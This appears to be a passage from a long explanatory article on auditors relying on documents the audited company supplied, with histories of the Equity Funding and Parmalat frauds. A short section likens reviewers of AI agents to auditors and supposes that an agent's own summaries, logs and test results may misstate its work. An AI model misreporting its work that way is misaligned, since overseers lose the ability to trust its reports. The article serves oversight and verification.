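# Audit failures caused by relying on documents supplied by the audited party, and what they imply for checking AI agents

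## Why it matters where an auditor's evidence comes from

In a financial audit, an accountant from outside a company examines its accounts. The company's managers prepare the financial statements, which show what the company owns and owes on a given date and what it earned and spent over the year. Shareholders, lenders and regulators rely on these statements, though few of them could check any of the figures. The auditor checks some of the underlying records and then publishes an opinion on the statements as a whole.

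The difficulty is that most of those records come from the company itself. In several large accounting frauds since the 1960s, including Parmalat, Satyam and Wirecard, the auditors had documents on file that appeared to prove that money existed. The company had forged those documents, had handled them on their way to the auditor, or had influence over the people who signed them.

### What an auditor's opinion claims

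An auditor's opinion gives "reasonable assurance" that the financial statements are free from material misstatement, meaning any wrong or missing information significant enough to matter to someone who relies on them. The international fraud standard, reprinted in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), describes this level of assurance as "high, but not absolute", which is less than many readers assume. A misstatement can arise from error or from fraud, and only intent separates the two. Under the standard, the company's management and board have the primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud. The standard also acknowledges that a properly planned audit may still miss a fraud. Auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than by other employees, according to the standard, because managers can alter the accounting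 records and override the controls that restrain everyone else. Even so, the standard does not allow auditors to settle for less than persuasive evidence.

A company that reports a figure in its accounts is making several claims, which auditors call assertions. If it reports $50 million in a bank account, it claims that the money exists on the date of the accounts, that the company has a right to it, that the amount is correct, and that the accounts describe it fairly. It also claims that the accounts as a whole leave nothing out, an assertion called completeness.

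An auditor can confirm that a lorry exists by going to look at it, but a bank balance is only an entry in the bank's ledger. That ledger is the system of record for the balance, which means it holds the authoritative entry. The company's own books hold only the company's version of the number. If the books show $50 million and the bank's ledger shows nothing, the company has nothing to withdraw. To test whether the balance exists, an auditor therefore has to check the company's figure against the bank's entry, preferably by a route the company does not control.

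### How auditing standards rank evidence

Audit evidence is the information an auditor uses to decide whether a claim in the accounts is true. American auditors of listed companies follow the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is also more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and an original document is more reliable than a copy or scan.

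These are separate comparisons and general tendencies, but for a bank balance they combine into a rough ranking. The most reliable evidence is a statement of the balance that the bank sends directly to the auditor. Next is a bank statement that the company's finance department received and passed on. The bank may well have written all of it, but someone at the company has had the chance to change it. The company's own cash ledger is the least reliable, because the people who wrote it are also making the claim that the auditor is testing.

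Outside documents that reach the auditor through the company cause the most trouble, because a document with a bank's letterhead looks like outside evidence whichever way it came. For fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, a PCAOB rule requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of outside information that the company gives them in electronic form (PCAOB policy statement, 2025). They must find out where the company got the information and how the company received, stored and processed it. They must then either test whether the company modified it or test the company's controls over it.

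The PCAOB standard also allows auditors to question company staff, but the answers alone are never enough to support a conclusion about a claim in the accounts. Under the same standard, more evidence cannot make up for poor quality, so twelve monthly bank statements from the same forger prove no more than one.

Audit evidence needs to be relevant as well as reliable. Reliability is how far an auditor can depend on a piece of information, given its source and how it arrived. Relevance is whether the information bears on the claim being tested. A genuine letter from a bank stating the balance on December 31 is reliable, and it is relevant to whether the money existed on that day. It doesn't show whether the company has unrecorded debts at a different bank, and it may leave out that the company has pledged the money as security for a loan. A schedule in which the company lists every account,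 pledge and loan would address all of those questions, but the company has a reason to slant the answers. PCAOB staff note in their guidance that the more relevant information may not be the most reliable, in which case an auditor needs additional evidence to make up the shortfall.

A forger can easily produce relevant evidence, because the auditor's request names the bank, the date and the account, and a false reply can match them exactly. Reliability is harder to fake, at least if the auditor pays attention to how the reply arrived as well as what it says.

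### One bank confirmation, step by step

Auditors usually get the most reliable evidence through a confirmation, which is a reply about a balance or transaction that an outside party, called the confirming party, sends directly to the auditor. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* governs the procedure in the United States. For example, a company's books might show $50 million at a foreign bank on December 31. If the auditor wants to know whether the money is there, the bank is the confirming party.

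The auditor begins by choosing which accounts to confirm, but the list of accounts normally comes from the company. This gives the company its first chance to intervene, by leaving an account off the list or by giving plausible reasons why one is not worth confirming.

Next the auditor needs an address for the bank and, ideally, the name of someone there who knows the account. The quickest place to find both is the company's contact file. But if the company supplies a false address, or a real one where a friend opens the post, the reply will be worthless even if the auditor does everything else correctly. The standard therefore requires the auditor to determine that the request is properly addressed, and to consider anything known about the confirming party's motives and its independence from the company.

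The auditor's request can state the balance and ask the bank to confirm it, or leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. A blank form may give better evidence because the bank can't complete it just by signing, but it takes more effort, so fewer banks may reply. Banks ordinarily want their customer's consent before they disclose a balance, which gives the company a legitimate part in this step. Company staff can then offer to post the request themselves, but whoever carries the envelope can replace it or throw it away, so the auditor should send it directly to the bank.

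The bank checks its ledger and replies. The reply should go straight to the auditor, but the company may intercept and alter it, or write a false one. The PCAOB lists warning signs: the reply comes from a different address than the one on the request, it does not identify the sender, or nothing in it shows that the sender saw the request. If the bank sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor has to ask for it again, and must treat the matter as a non-response if nothing comes directly. These precautions protect against tampering along the way, but much less against collusion, which is secret cooperation between the audited party and someone who appears independent of it. A colluding bank employee can sign a false balance and send it from the right address with the right form attached. The international fraud standard, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition, warns that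 collusion may lead an auditor to find evidence persuasive when it is false.

Last, the auditor compares the reply with the books. Suppose the bank reports $38 million. The company will probably have an explanation, such as a $12 million transfer between two accounts that was still in transit at year-end, and it may be true. But the supporting papers are likely to come from the company, and an auditor who accepts them without further checks is again relying on weaker evidence that the company has handled. The same can happen when no reply arrives and the auditor has to use other procedures. For cash, the PCAOB suggests a good alternative, which is to view the account directly on the bank's own secure website.

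The confirmation channel is the whole route a request and its reply take, including who picks the address, who sends the request, who answers it and who delivers the reply. Naming a bank as the respondent gives little protection if the audited company controls any part of that route. An intermediary, such as an electronic platform that carries requests and replies, adds another part for the auditor to assess.

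Auditors confirmed balances long before any rule required it. Robert Montgomery's 1912 textbook already discussed confirming bank deposits and debts owed by customers. The requirement grew out of the fraud at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, which came to light in 1938. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Use of Confirmation* (2023), the company had fraudulently reported inventories and receivables (money owed by customers), and the auditors failed to detect this with procedures that did not include confirmation. In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants responded with Statement on Auditing Procedure No. 1, which required auditors to confirm receivables by writing to the customers, unless they could justify an exception. From 1942 until the early 1970s, auditors who had not done so had to disclose it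 in their report. The rule did not cover bank deposits. Many large firms' manuals came to recommend or require cash confirmations, but the American standard did not require auditors to confirm cash, or to look directly at the bank's information, until a revision that the PCAOB adopted in 2023.

### The presumption that documents are genuine

A large audit involves thousands of invoices, contracts and statements. The auditor cannot confirm every one with a third party, and for most of them reads what the company provides. Standard-setters long dealt with this through a presumption. Under the older wording of the fraud standard, which Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB) keeps in its national version, an auditor "may accept records and documents as genuine" unless there is reason to believe otherwise, in which case the auditor must investigate.

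The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards, deleted that sentence when it revised ISA 240, its standard on fraud, in 2025. An IAASB fact sheet (2025) mentions the removal of language that could undermine professional skepticism, the questioning attitude auditors are supposed to keep throughout their work. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) records that accounting firms and professional bodies opposed the change because they considered the idea foundational and feared that deleting it would seem to widen auditors' duties. Regulators wanted the board to go further and also remove the idea from ISA 200, the standard on the general aims of an audit.

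The duty that remains in ISA 240 is conditional, much as before. If something during the audit leads the auditor to believe that a document may not be authentic, or that someone has changed its terms without disclosing it, the auditor must investigate further. Under the accompanying guidance in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text, auditors need not perform procedures designed specifically to uncover signs of this. Examples of these signs include duplicated serial numbers, an unexpected logo or address, fonts that differ from other documents of the same origin, and an electronic file last edited after its supposed completion. American auditors work under a similar rule, and the PCAOB does not expect them to be experts in authenticating documents.

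ISA 240 no longer says that auditors may presume documents are genuine, but in practice they largely still do. They have to investigate only if they notice signs of forgery, so if a careful forgery shows none, they need not check further. There is a reasonable case for this limit, since checking every document for forgery would turn an audit into a criminal investigation and cost many times as much. The IAASB declined to require a "suspicious mindset" in order to keep financial audits distinct from forensic ones. The case is weaker for a few very large bank balances than for thousands of small invoices, because auditors can cheaply confirm a few balances directly with the banks.

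The revision has not yet taken effect. It applies to audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026 (IAASB, 2025), so companies that report by calendar year will first be audited under the new wording for their 2027 accounts. The presumption still stands in the guidance to ISA 200. The Public Interest Oversight Board, which supervises the IAASB, objected to this and noted that several major scandals of recent years involved auditor failures over falsified documents (PIOB, 2026). New drafts propose deleting the sentence from ISA 200 as well. They would also require auditors to evaluate the reliability of information, whereas they now only have to consider it. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) adds that auditors would not have to consider the authenticity of every document. Comments close on December 15, 2026, according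 to the IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final standards.

### Reports from AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. It might fix a fault in a program or issue refunds to a list of customers. When it finishes, it usually reports on its work to the person in charge. Agent-provided evidence means the summaries, logs, screenshots and test results that reach a reviewer through the agent that did the work. In the refund example, the agent's message that all the refunds went through is agent-provided evidence, produced separately from the system of record, which is the payment provider's ledger.

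An AI agent under review is in the position of the audited party, because the reviewer is checking its claims, often using only material that the agent wrote or selected. Like an auditor with a bank letter, the reviewer has to ask whether the evidence came from the system of record and whether the party under review could have changed it on the way.

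## Equity Funding, 1964 to 1973: computer-made records and a false bank address

Equity Funding Corporation of America sold mutual funds and life insurance from Los Angeles. It went public in 1964, reported steadily rising profits, and filed for bankruptcy in April 1973, when investors learned that its managers had invented much of the business. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants appointed a committee to decide whether auditing standards needed to change. The committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) explains how company staff deceived the auditors at each step.

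### Invented loans and invented policies

The company's main product combined an investment with insurance. A customer might buy $1,000 of mutual fund shares, pledge them as security for a $400 loan from Equity Funding, and use the loan to pay the first year's premium on a life insurance policy. The customer borrowed again for each later premium, and after ten years sold enough shares to repay the loans. Equity Funding counted each loan as an asset and earned a commission on each sale.

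The fraud began when someone added nonexistent loans to the company's ledger and the same sum to its commission income. This raised reported profits but brought in no cash. Grosman was the partner at the accounting firm Touche Ross who audited the company after its collapse. In *How to audit a known fraud* (1976), he describes the false bookkeeping as one accounting entry a month or a quarter, made without a computer until at least 1969.

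Equity Funding's life insurance subsidiary raised cash from invented policies by reinsuring them. An insurer that reinsures a policy passes the risk and most of the later premiums to another insurer in return for a payment at the start. Reinsurers paid the subsidiary about 180% of the first year's premium. That figure included the premium itself, which the subsidiary kept, so the cash they sent was about 80%, or about $80 on a policy with a $100 premium.

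If nobody had bought the policy, the $80 was pure gain for the first year. *Those daring young con men of equity funding* (Robertson, 1973) reports that from the second year the subsidiary had to hand the reinsurer 90% of each renewal premium, though no customer was paying one. To raise that $90, it had to invent and reinsure new policies with premiums of about $112. The following year it owed renewals on both batches. If none of the invented policies lapsed, the total would more than double every year. Using more detailed assumptions, an accountant calculated for Robertson that a company starting with $1 million of reinsured premiums would have to invent $250 million of insurance by the fifth year and over $3.7 billion in the tenth year alone.

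At the end of 1971, Equity Funding's life insurance subsidiary reported $2.2 billion of insurance in force. The AICPA committee classed about $1.3 billion of it as fictitious. A year later, about $2.1 billion of the reported $3.2 billion was fictitious. When Equity Funding went bankrupt, its books included $143.4 million of invented or fraudulently inflated assets, of which $62.3 million were fictitious loans.

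When Grosman and his colleagues arrived, the ledger showed about $108 million of customer loans, but the individual loans in the computer file totaled only $43 million. An auditor who added up the individual loans and compared the sum with the ledger would have seen the gap, so to hide the loan fraud, the company's staff had to control what the auditors added up.

### The loan list and the borrowers' replies

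At first the company just padded the total on its list of loans. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Weiner* (1978), a federal appeals court's decision on the criminal convictions of three of the auditors, describes a $2 million "plug" in the 1969 accounts, an amount included in the printed total that matched no loan on the list. In the next year's audit the plug was $10 million. An accountant named Frank West found it by adding up a few sample pages and multiplying by the number of pages, which gave a figure far below the printed total. Company staff then wrote a false reconciliation, a schedule that claims to explain a difference, and gave it to West's supervisor, Solomon Block, who asked nothing further. The executive who fabricated the supporting documents for it later testified that checking the schedules would have exposed it.

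For the 1972 audit, Equity Funding's staff had the computer list the real loans over and over until the total matched the ledger. By Robertson's figures, this turned about 20,000 customer accounts into about 50,000. The staff left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. A repeated full number would have shown that the company had counted a loan twice. But three digits allow only 1,000 different numbers, so each would appear about fifty times on average in a list of 50,000, and repeats gave no cause for suspicion.

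Every line copied a real loan, so an auditor who asked for the paperwork could usually see a genuine promissory note. The company risked exposure if the auditor picked the same loan twice. The AICPA committee learned that when this happened, staff produced the file of another real loan with the same balance and the same last three digits, or forged a file.

The auditors also wrote to borrowers, which should have given them evidence from outside the company's records. Robertson reported that they chose 2,000 loans to confirm. Someone in on the fraud ran the sample through the computer to recover the real names and find the duplicates, then supplied other names and addresses for them. Some belonged to employees or their friends, who had been told how to answer. According to one story, some came from the guest list for an executive's wedding. The auditors could receive these replies directly,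 as a confirmation requires, but the replies were not independent evidence because the company had chosen who would write them.

### Policy files made on request

To check the insurance policies, auditors picked a sample from the subsidiary's list and asked to see the files. Staff then wrote an application, a medical report and a policy for each invented customer, or brought out the file of a real customer whose policy had ended. The company later opened a separate office to produce such files in advance. According to Robertson, the young women working there seem not to have understood what the files were for, and they were far from finished when the scandal broke.

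No auditor checked with policyholders until rumours of fraud were circulating in 1973. Fred Levin, the executive in charge of insurance, had forbidden it, saying it would upset the salesmen. The AICPA committee explained that auditors did not normally insist on this check because a policy is mainly a liability to the insurer, a promise to pay out later, and companies have little reason to exaggerate their liabilities. Equity Funding did have a reason, because it could sell the policies on to reinsurers for cash.

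One reinsurer, Ranger National, did send accountants to check. In early 1971 the accounting firm, Peat, Marwick, Mitchell, found problems in more than a fifth of the policies it sampled. It then wrote to the salesmen named on the doubtful policies and received confirmations in reply to 49 of its 66 letters. A participant in the fraud told Robertson he had the impression that the branches had orders to confirm whatever they were asked. On a later visit, company officials claimed to be too busy to help, and the accountants left and did not return.

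In March 1973 Equity Funding's auditors, Seidman & Seidman, finally telephoned people listed in some suspicious blocks of policies. Of the 35 people they reached, six confirmed having the listed policies. The auditors chose blocks they already suspected, so the result can't be used to estimate how many of the company's policies were false, but it shows how quickly they could expose false records by asking people directly.

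### The false bank in Chicago

At the end of 1972, Equity Funding's parent company owed its insurance subsidiary $24 million on paper. Under state insurance rules, debts owed by affiliated companies did not count towards the capital an insurer must hold, so the parent recorded a transfer of $24 million in bonds to settle the debt. The bonds did not exist, but the company claimed that American National Bank and Trust Co. in Chicago was holding them.

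The AICPA committee quotes the account of the bankrupt company's court-appointed trustee. Managers leased an office in Chicago under the name "American National Trust", at a different address from the real bank. They mailed letters to the office addressed to "American National Bank" so that postal workers would get used to delivering mail under that name to the false address. They also printed a list of the bonds on a company computer and gave it to the auditors. When the auditors asked for a confirmation from the bank, someone at the company prepared the request, addressed it to the false office and gave it to the auditors to mail.

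An officer of Equity Funding flew to Chicago to receive the auditors' letter, but the auditors had forgotten to post it. When nothing came for several days, the conspirators feared that the post office had delivered the letter to the real bank, which would have replied that it held no such bonds. Once the auditors posted the letter, it arrived at the false office, and the officer apparently signed it and returned it to them in Los Angeles.

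The auditors had mailed the request themselves, but to an address the company had given them. Peregrine Financial exploited the same weakness decades later with a false bank address. The committee pointed out that checking that an address is valid was already a customary part of a confirmation in 1972.

Ronald Secrist, an employee whom the company had dismissed in February 1973, exposed the fraud in early March by telling New York's insurance regulator and a securities analyst, Raymond Dirks, about the invented policies. L. William Seidman (1974), of Seidman & Seidman, recalled in a memorandum to the President that the audit was still in progress when Dirks contacted the firm. On March 30, Illinois insurance examiners visited the real American National Bank and learned that the bonds had never been there. According to staff papers attached to the SEC chairman's testimony, *Statement of the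 Honorable Ray Garrett, Jr* (Garrett, 1973), examiners from Illinois and California had by that date spent days at the company's offices without finding a single false policy or record.

### A bank that the company owned

Equity Funding also claimed to have invested $2 million in commercial paper, a form of short-term company debt, issued by a Yugoslav firm called Apatex. The paper was supposedly held by Bishops Bank, which Equity Funding had bought in 1969. The bank had apparently supplied a false notice that Equity Funding had bought the paper.

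The auditors could have used the correct address and received a letter signed by a real bank officer. The AICPA committee held that such a letter would still not have been adequate evidence, because a custodian owned by the audited company is not independent of it. Such a custodian is in the same position as the company's own finance department. Inspecting the paper would not have helped either. Bishops Bank regularly traded in Apatex debt and might have had some in stock, so an auditor could have counted $2 million of genuine paper in its vault without learning who owned it.

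### Why the committee called it "computer-assisted fraud"

Newspapers had presented Equity Funding as a computer fraud. The committee preferred "computer-assisted fraud", because people made the main false entries by hand. The computer reduced the work of covering them up. It printed the list of repeated loans, and in 1972 it rebuilt the insurance subsidiary's journals for the whole year so that the invented policies appeared to have come in at a normal pace, rather than in a sudden one-month jump that might have raised questions. Clerks could have done the same on paper, but it would have taken an enormous amount of work. Grosman agreed, and called the case an ordinary securities fraud that used no special technology.

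Even so, the saving in labour made large numbers of detailed records weaker evidence that a total was real. An auditor who saw tens of thousands of individual entries behind a total might once have reasoned that nobody would go to the trouble of inventing them all. At Equity Funding, a computer could produce the entries in a batch once someone had decided what they should add up to.

### Would ordinary checks have found it?

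The AICPA committee concluded that customary procedures, "properly applied", would have given a reasonable degree of assurance of finding fraud at Equity Funding. To check the loans, auditors would normally have a list of names and full account numbers prepared under their own control, then reconcile it to the ledger. They would also compare commission income with commission expense. A real sale earned the company a commission and required it to pay one to the salesman, whereas an invented sale produced only income. Staff had hidden the mismatch in the group's published accounts by relabelling other costs as commissions, but the subsidiary's own books still showed it.

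The committee proposed few changes. It suggested that the profession consider having auditors confirm some policies with policyholders when reinsurance could raise an insurer's profits, and it left transactions between related companies to another committee. It admitted that ordinary procedures might have failed on the Apatex investment and on large debts owed by foreign companies that Equity Funding secretly controlled.

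The committee's general conclusion describes what a proper audit would have found. The committee did not establish which procedures the auditors had carried out, because assigning fault was not part of its task. Two of its five members objected to publishing the report while lawsuits continued, partly because they worried that readers would infer from the lack of new recommendations that the audits had been deficient. That inference is natural. If the usual checks would have exposed the fraud and it still went undetected for years, the simplest explanation is that someone did not carry them out.

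Much of the missing evidence came from the criminal trial of three accountants, Julian Weiner, Marvin Lichtig and Solomon Block. A jury convicted them in May 1975, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions three years later. Weiner was the partner in charge. Lichtig supervised the work at Equity Funding until 1968, when he left to become an officer of the company, and Block succeeded him. Samuel Lowell, the company's controller, testified that he had arranged false confirmations several times at Weiner's request. Lowell also said Block had pointed out that some of the envelopes had unlikely postmarks. The audit files contained no requests to confirm the collateral behind the loans.

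Lowell's account deserves some caution because he had pleaded guilty himself and because an appeals court reads the evidence in the light most favourable to the verdict. The trial judge thought the auditors had been victims of the fraud for some time before they learned of it and then helped it continue.

The convictions make the case a poor test of the committee's claim, because audits in which the men in charge suppressed questions cannot show whether honest confirmations would have worked. The work of Haskins & Sells, a different firm that audited the insurance subsidiary from 1968 to 1971, raises more doubt about ordinary practice. Robertson reported that this firm regarded the premiums arriving from the parent as the best proof that policyholders existed. But for most of the business, those premiums were entries in accounts between two companies in the same group, which the group settled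 in lump sums. The AICPA committee said an auditor should have followed the premiums into the sister company's records, where the fictitious loans were. This is reasonable advice, but it requires more work than an auditor would usually need to do at an insurer that collected premiums in cash.

### Where an auditor can stop

The AICPA committee also argued that no amount of checking can make an audit certain. Suppose a customer of the audited company writes to confirm a debt. The auditor could inspect the customer's own books, or ask for a certificate from the customer's auditor. To verify the signature, the auditor could ask another officer to vouch for the signer, and then someone else to vouch for that officer. The committee wrote that there is "no ultimate stopping place", and that each extra step adds to the cost of the audit without guaranteeing certainty. An auditor with no reason for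 suspicion must at some point accept a document as genuine, and the fraud standards long included this presumption.

This logic is hard to fault, but the committee assumed that each further step adds confidence, and that depends on who controls the answer. If the auditors had asked the false Chicago office for a second signature, or for proof of the signer's authority, the same Equity Funding officer could have provided both. Looking up the bank's address independently would have taken a few minutes, and the letter would have gone to the real bank, which had no such bonds. An auditor can't check everything, but can choose a check whose answer the company doesn't control.

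The committee's argument about cost was stronger than this example suggests. After the collapse, Grosman's team sent a confirmation request to every policyholder in the subsidiary's files. Planning took about a month, and eight people then worked on it for another two or three months. Many people with valid policies never replied, despite the publicity. Banks took months to authenticate documents, and other outsiders refused to help, some because they feared being sued. Auditors could not confirm every policy at every insurer each year, but they could telephone a few dozen policyholders.

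The committee also permits auditors to stop only while nothing looks wrong. At Equity Funding, the auditors had a loan list without names, a $10 million gap in a total and confirmations with odd postmarks. The committee thought the company's internal controls were weak enough to make an auditor extend the usual tests.

The argument is strongest when the outsider may not be independent. Equity Funding's books showed $12.7 million due from Estudios, a Panamanian company. The trustee later determined that Equity Funding secretly controlled Estudios, and he could not find its officers or any sign of a business. If Estudios had confirmed the debt from its proper address, the letter would have been genuine but worthless as evidence, and the auditor would have had to investigate who controlled the company to discover this.

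Former employees can look independent in a similar way. In 1971, according to Garrett, SEC staff heard suggestions that Equity Funding had overstated its assets. The staff questioned three former employees, who all said there were no irregularities, and concluded that the suggestions had no basis. One of the three, John Templeton, had been controller when the company prepared its 1968 accounts. He later testified at the auditors' trial that he had been unable to support the loan figure in those accounts.

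## Parmalat, 2003: a forged letter from Bank of America

Calisto Tanzi founded the Italian dairy company Parmalat in 1961. By 2003 it had about 36,000 employees, businesses in some thirty countries and €4.2 billion of cash on its books. Most of that, about €3.95 billion in cash and securities, was supposedly in one account at Bank of America in New York. The account did not exist, and someone had forged the bank letter confirming it.

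Equity Funding's managers had to keep tens of thousands of small false records consistent. Parmalat's managers also forged many documents, but they placed so much of the company's fictitious assets in one bank account that a three-line fax from the bank was enough to expose the fraud.

### What Bonlat was for

The account was in the name of Bonlat Financing Corporation, a Parmalat subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. Parmalat was losing more than $300 million a year in Latin America by 1995, according to Time's *How It All Went So Sour*, and its managers hid the losses in offshore companies. In *Corporate Governance Failures* (2005), Claudio Storelli reconstructed the method, largely from the executives' testimony and a book by Italian financial journalists.

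As a simplified example, suppose a South American business had lost €100 million. Parmalat would record a sale of worthless assets to an offshore subsidiary for €100 million, so that its books showed money owed to it instead of a loss. The subsidiary now owed €100 million it could not pay. Debts between companies in the same group cancel out in the group's combined accounts, so the subsidiary needed €100 million of assets that seemed to come from outside the group. Parmalat's staff supplied them by forging sales to outsiders.

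Bonlat took over this role from three Caribbean shell companies in 1999. Its best-known transaction was a sale of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to a Cuban state importer for $620 million. The milk had supposedly come through a company in Singapore whose chief executive, on paper, was the switchboard operator at Parmalat's head office. Fausto Tonna, Parmalat's chief financial officer until 2003, later remarked that the shipment would have come to 60 gallons of milk for every Cuban, a calculation an auditor could have made without requesting any documents.

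Bonlat also had to show where it kept the money its customers had supposedly paid. Tonna testified that he and his colleagues picked Bank of America at random. Each quarter, according to Storelli, they estimated how much debt Bonlat had built up, decided what results the group should report, and produced documents to match. By the end of 2002, Bonlat had about $7 billion of worthless assets on its books.

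### The letter of March 6

Consob's *Relazione per l'anno 2003* (2004), the annual report of Italy's stock market regulator, states that the €3.95 billion did not exist and that Parmalat had recorded it based on a false statement from an American financial institution. The SEC's *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, a summary of the American regulator's fraud complaint, alleges that Bonlat's auditors approved its 2002 accounts based on the forged confirmation. No court tried these allegations, because Parmalat settled the case in July 2004.

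How the forger made the letter is less certain. Tonna, who confessed to taking part, described using a scanner, a computer and a printer to create the false account. This is consistent with a report in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, relayed in Just Food's *Italy Parmalat reported to be heading for bankruptcy*, that the company had apparently used a scanner to copy the bank's logo.

The route of the original request is even less clear. The auditors were the Italian member firm of Grant Thornton, an international accounting network. According to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*, Grant Thornton had obtained the letter during its audit of Bonlat. The magazine did not report who gave the auditors the letter, and the SEC's summary does not identify who wrote or carried the request.

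If the auditors' request had reached Bank of America and the bank's own answer had reached the auditors, they would have learned in March what they learned in December. Perhaps the request never reached the bank, the bank did not answer it, or someone replaced the answer. The auditors may also have accepted a letter from Parmalat without writing to the bank. In each of these cases, someone was able to pass off a false reply as the bank's. The remaining possibility is that the auditors knew the letter was false.

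Grant Thornton's Italian chairman, Lorenzo Penca, denied this. "If anything, it was we who were victims of grave fraud," he said in a statement quoted by the Taipei Times (2003). But Luciano Del Soldato, who also served as Parmalat's chief financial officer, testified that two Grant Thornton partners had advised the company to set up Bonlat. Tonna and an internal accountant, Gianfranco Bocchi, said that Penca and the partner in charge of the audit, Maurizio Bianchi, knew the company's real condition and helped to hide it. The Los Angeles Times' *Judges Question Parmalat's Finance Directors, Auditor* reported that police had detained both men on suspicion of having suggested Bonlat's creation. All three accusers had an obvious reason to spread the blame, so their word alone does not prove that the auditors took part.

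Even honest auditors had good reason to doubt the letter. Parmalat claimed to have plenty of cash but kept borrowing, in one case at 6% in 2002, and investors were already asking why. The account also supposedly held more than nine-tenths of the group's cash. Grant Thornton could have looked up Bank of America's number in a directory and asked the bank whether it had written the letter.

### Why Deloitte did not see it

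Grant Thornton audited Bonlat, but investors relied on the accounts of the whole group, which Deloitte & Touche audited. Grant Thornton had been the group's main auditor from 1990 until Deloitte took over in 1999. Italian law required companies to change their audit firm every nine years, which gives a new firm the chance to find what the old one missed. Parmalat got around the rule by keeping Grant Thornton as auditor of most of its offshore companies. According to Consob, most of the falsification seems to have taken place in the important offshore companies that Grant Thornton audited.

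To approve the group's accounts, Deloitte relied heavily on what Grant Thornton told it about these companies. Grant Thornton's opinion on Bonlat's cash was only as reliable as the letter behind it, even though Grant Thornton was a professional firm outside Parmalat and could report to Deloitte without anyone at the company handling the report. Deloitte would have had two auditors' signatures on the figure but no information from the bank. To find out whether the cash existed, it would have needed to examine the confirmation, ask how Grant Thornton had obtained it, or write to Bank of America itself.

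The group had 213 companies spread over 50 countries at the end of 2002, according to Senato della Repubblica's *Sui rapporti tra il sistema delle imprese, i mercati finanziari* (2004), the report of an Italian parliamentary inquiry. Deloitte could hardly have repeated every local audit, so relying on another firm was defensible in general, but much less so for a single account that held nearly all the group's cash.

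Some of Parmalat's executives testified that they had created Bonlat, with Grant Thornton's help, to hide false transactions from Deloitte. If so, Deloitte was relying on a firm that was colluding with the audited party. Questioning that firm would have achieved little, but writing directly to the bank would still have exposed the forgery.

### Warnings from Argentina, Malta and Brazil

Deloitte's offices abroad had doubts about Parmalat. In late 1999 Esteban Pedro Villar, a partner in Buenos Aires, filed an internal "early warning report" about the company's Latin American business and sent Parmalat many questions. In June 2000 Tonna called the questions "offensive and ridiculous" in a fax to Adolfo Mamoli, the Deloitte partner in Milan, and ended Deloitte's work for Parmalat in Argentina. Deloitte backed down and approved the accounts, according to Time. Mamoli then told Villar to contact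 him before raising any issue with the client.

In Brazil, the Deloitte auditor Wanderley Olivetti objected so strongly to Parmalat's accounts that Mamoli took the matter to Deloitte's chief executive in New York. Deloitte overrode the objections, and Olivetti later left the Parmalat audit. It is unknown who moved him, and Deloitte said auditors change clients for many reasons.

The warning from Malta came closest to the false account. In a report dated March 28, 2003, Deloitte's Maltese office questioned a $7 billion transfer between Parmalat companies that later turned out to be fictitious. Parmalat approved its 2002 accounts, including the invented €3.95 billion, the same day. Storelli, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, writes that Deloitte's Italian firm received several warnings from abroad about Bonlat and other offshore companies but declined to investigate them, and that it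 worried Parmalat might drop it as auditor. That fear was realistic after what had happened in Argentina.

These offices had no bank letter showing that the account was false, but they had doubts that arose independently of Parmalat, Grant Thornton and Deloitte's Milan office. Milan could have used those doubts to decide which of Grant Thornton's figures to recheck. Deloitte maintained that it had behaved properly, and pointed out that the investigation of Parmalat began only after Deloitte's Italian firm drew attention to irregularities in October 2003.

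### The second request

Consob was suspicious because Parmalat's debts and its reported cash were both growing. From early July to the end of October 2003, it sent eleven formal requests for information to the directors, the audit firms and the board of statutory auditors, an internal supervisory body that Italian companies must have. The answers revealed how much of the group's money Bonlat claimed to hold. They also drew attention to about €500 million in Epicurum, a Cayman Islands fund that had not yet produced any accounts. On October 31, Deloitte announced that it could not approve Parmalat's accounts without more information about the fund.

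Parmalat promised to cash in the fund by December 4 but didn't. It then paid a €150 million bond four days late, which made little sense for a company with billions in the bank. On December 9, according to the SEC, Tanzi and his son met a New York investment firm about a possible buyout, and the son admitted that most of the cash was not there. The firm said Parmalat would have to disclose this publicly, and broke off the talks when it became clear that Parmalat would not.

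Under pressure from Consob, Grant Thornton now wrote to Bank of America to verify the account. The bank replied that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the letter of March 6 was false. This reply came nine months after Grant Thornton had approved Bonlat's accounts. Consob also asked the SEC to find out whether the money existed, which gave it a check that did not depend on Parmalat or its auditors.

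Published accounts give different dates for the bank's denial. The CFO's *Parmalat* put it as early as November. Storelli dated the bank's fax to December 9 in one passage, but elsewhere dated Grant Thornton's request to December 19, ten days after the supposed reply. The best-supported date is Wednesday, December 17. Parmalat gave that date in its disclosure on Friday, December 19, as the Taipei Times reported that weekend. It also fits Consob's chronology, in which the missing money came to light on December 18 and, the next day, the regulator alerted prosecutors and had Parmalat inform the market. Grant Thornton said it told Consob immediately after hearing from the bank, which would be hard to believe if the denial had arrived on December 9 or in November.

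PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accountants brought in after the collapse, examined the group in January 2004 and found €14.3 billion of debt, compared with the €1.82 billion Parmalat had reported.

### Who was to blame

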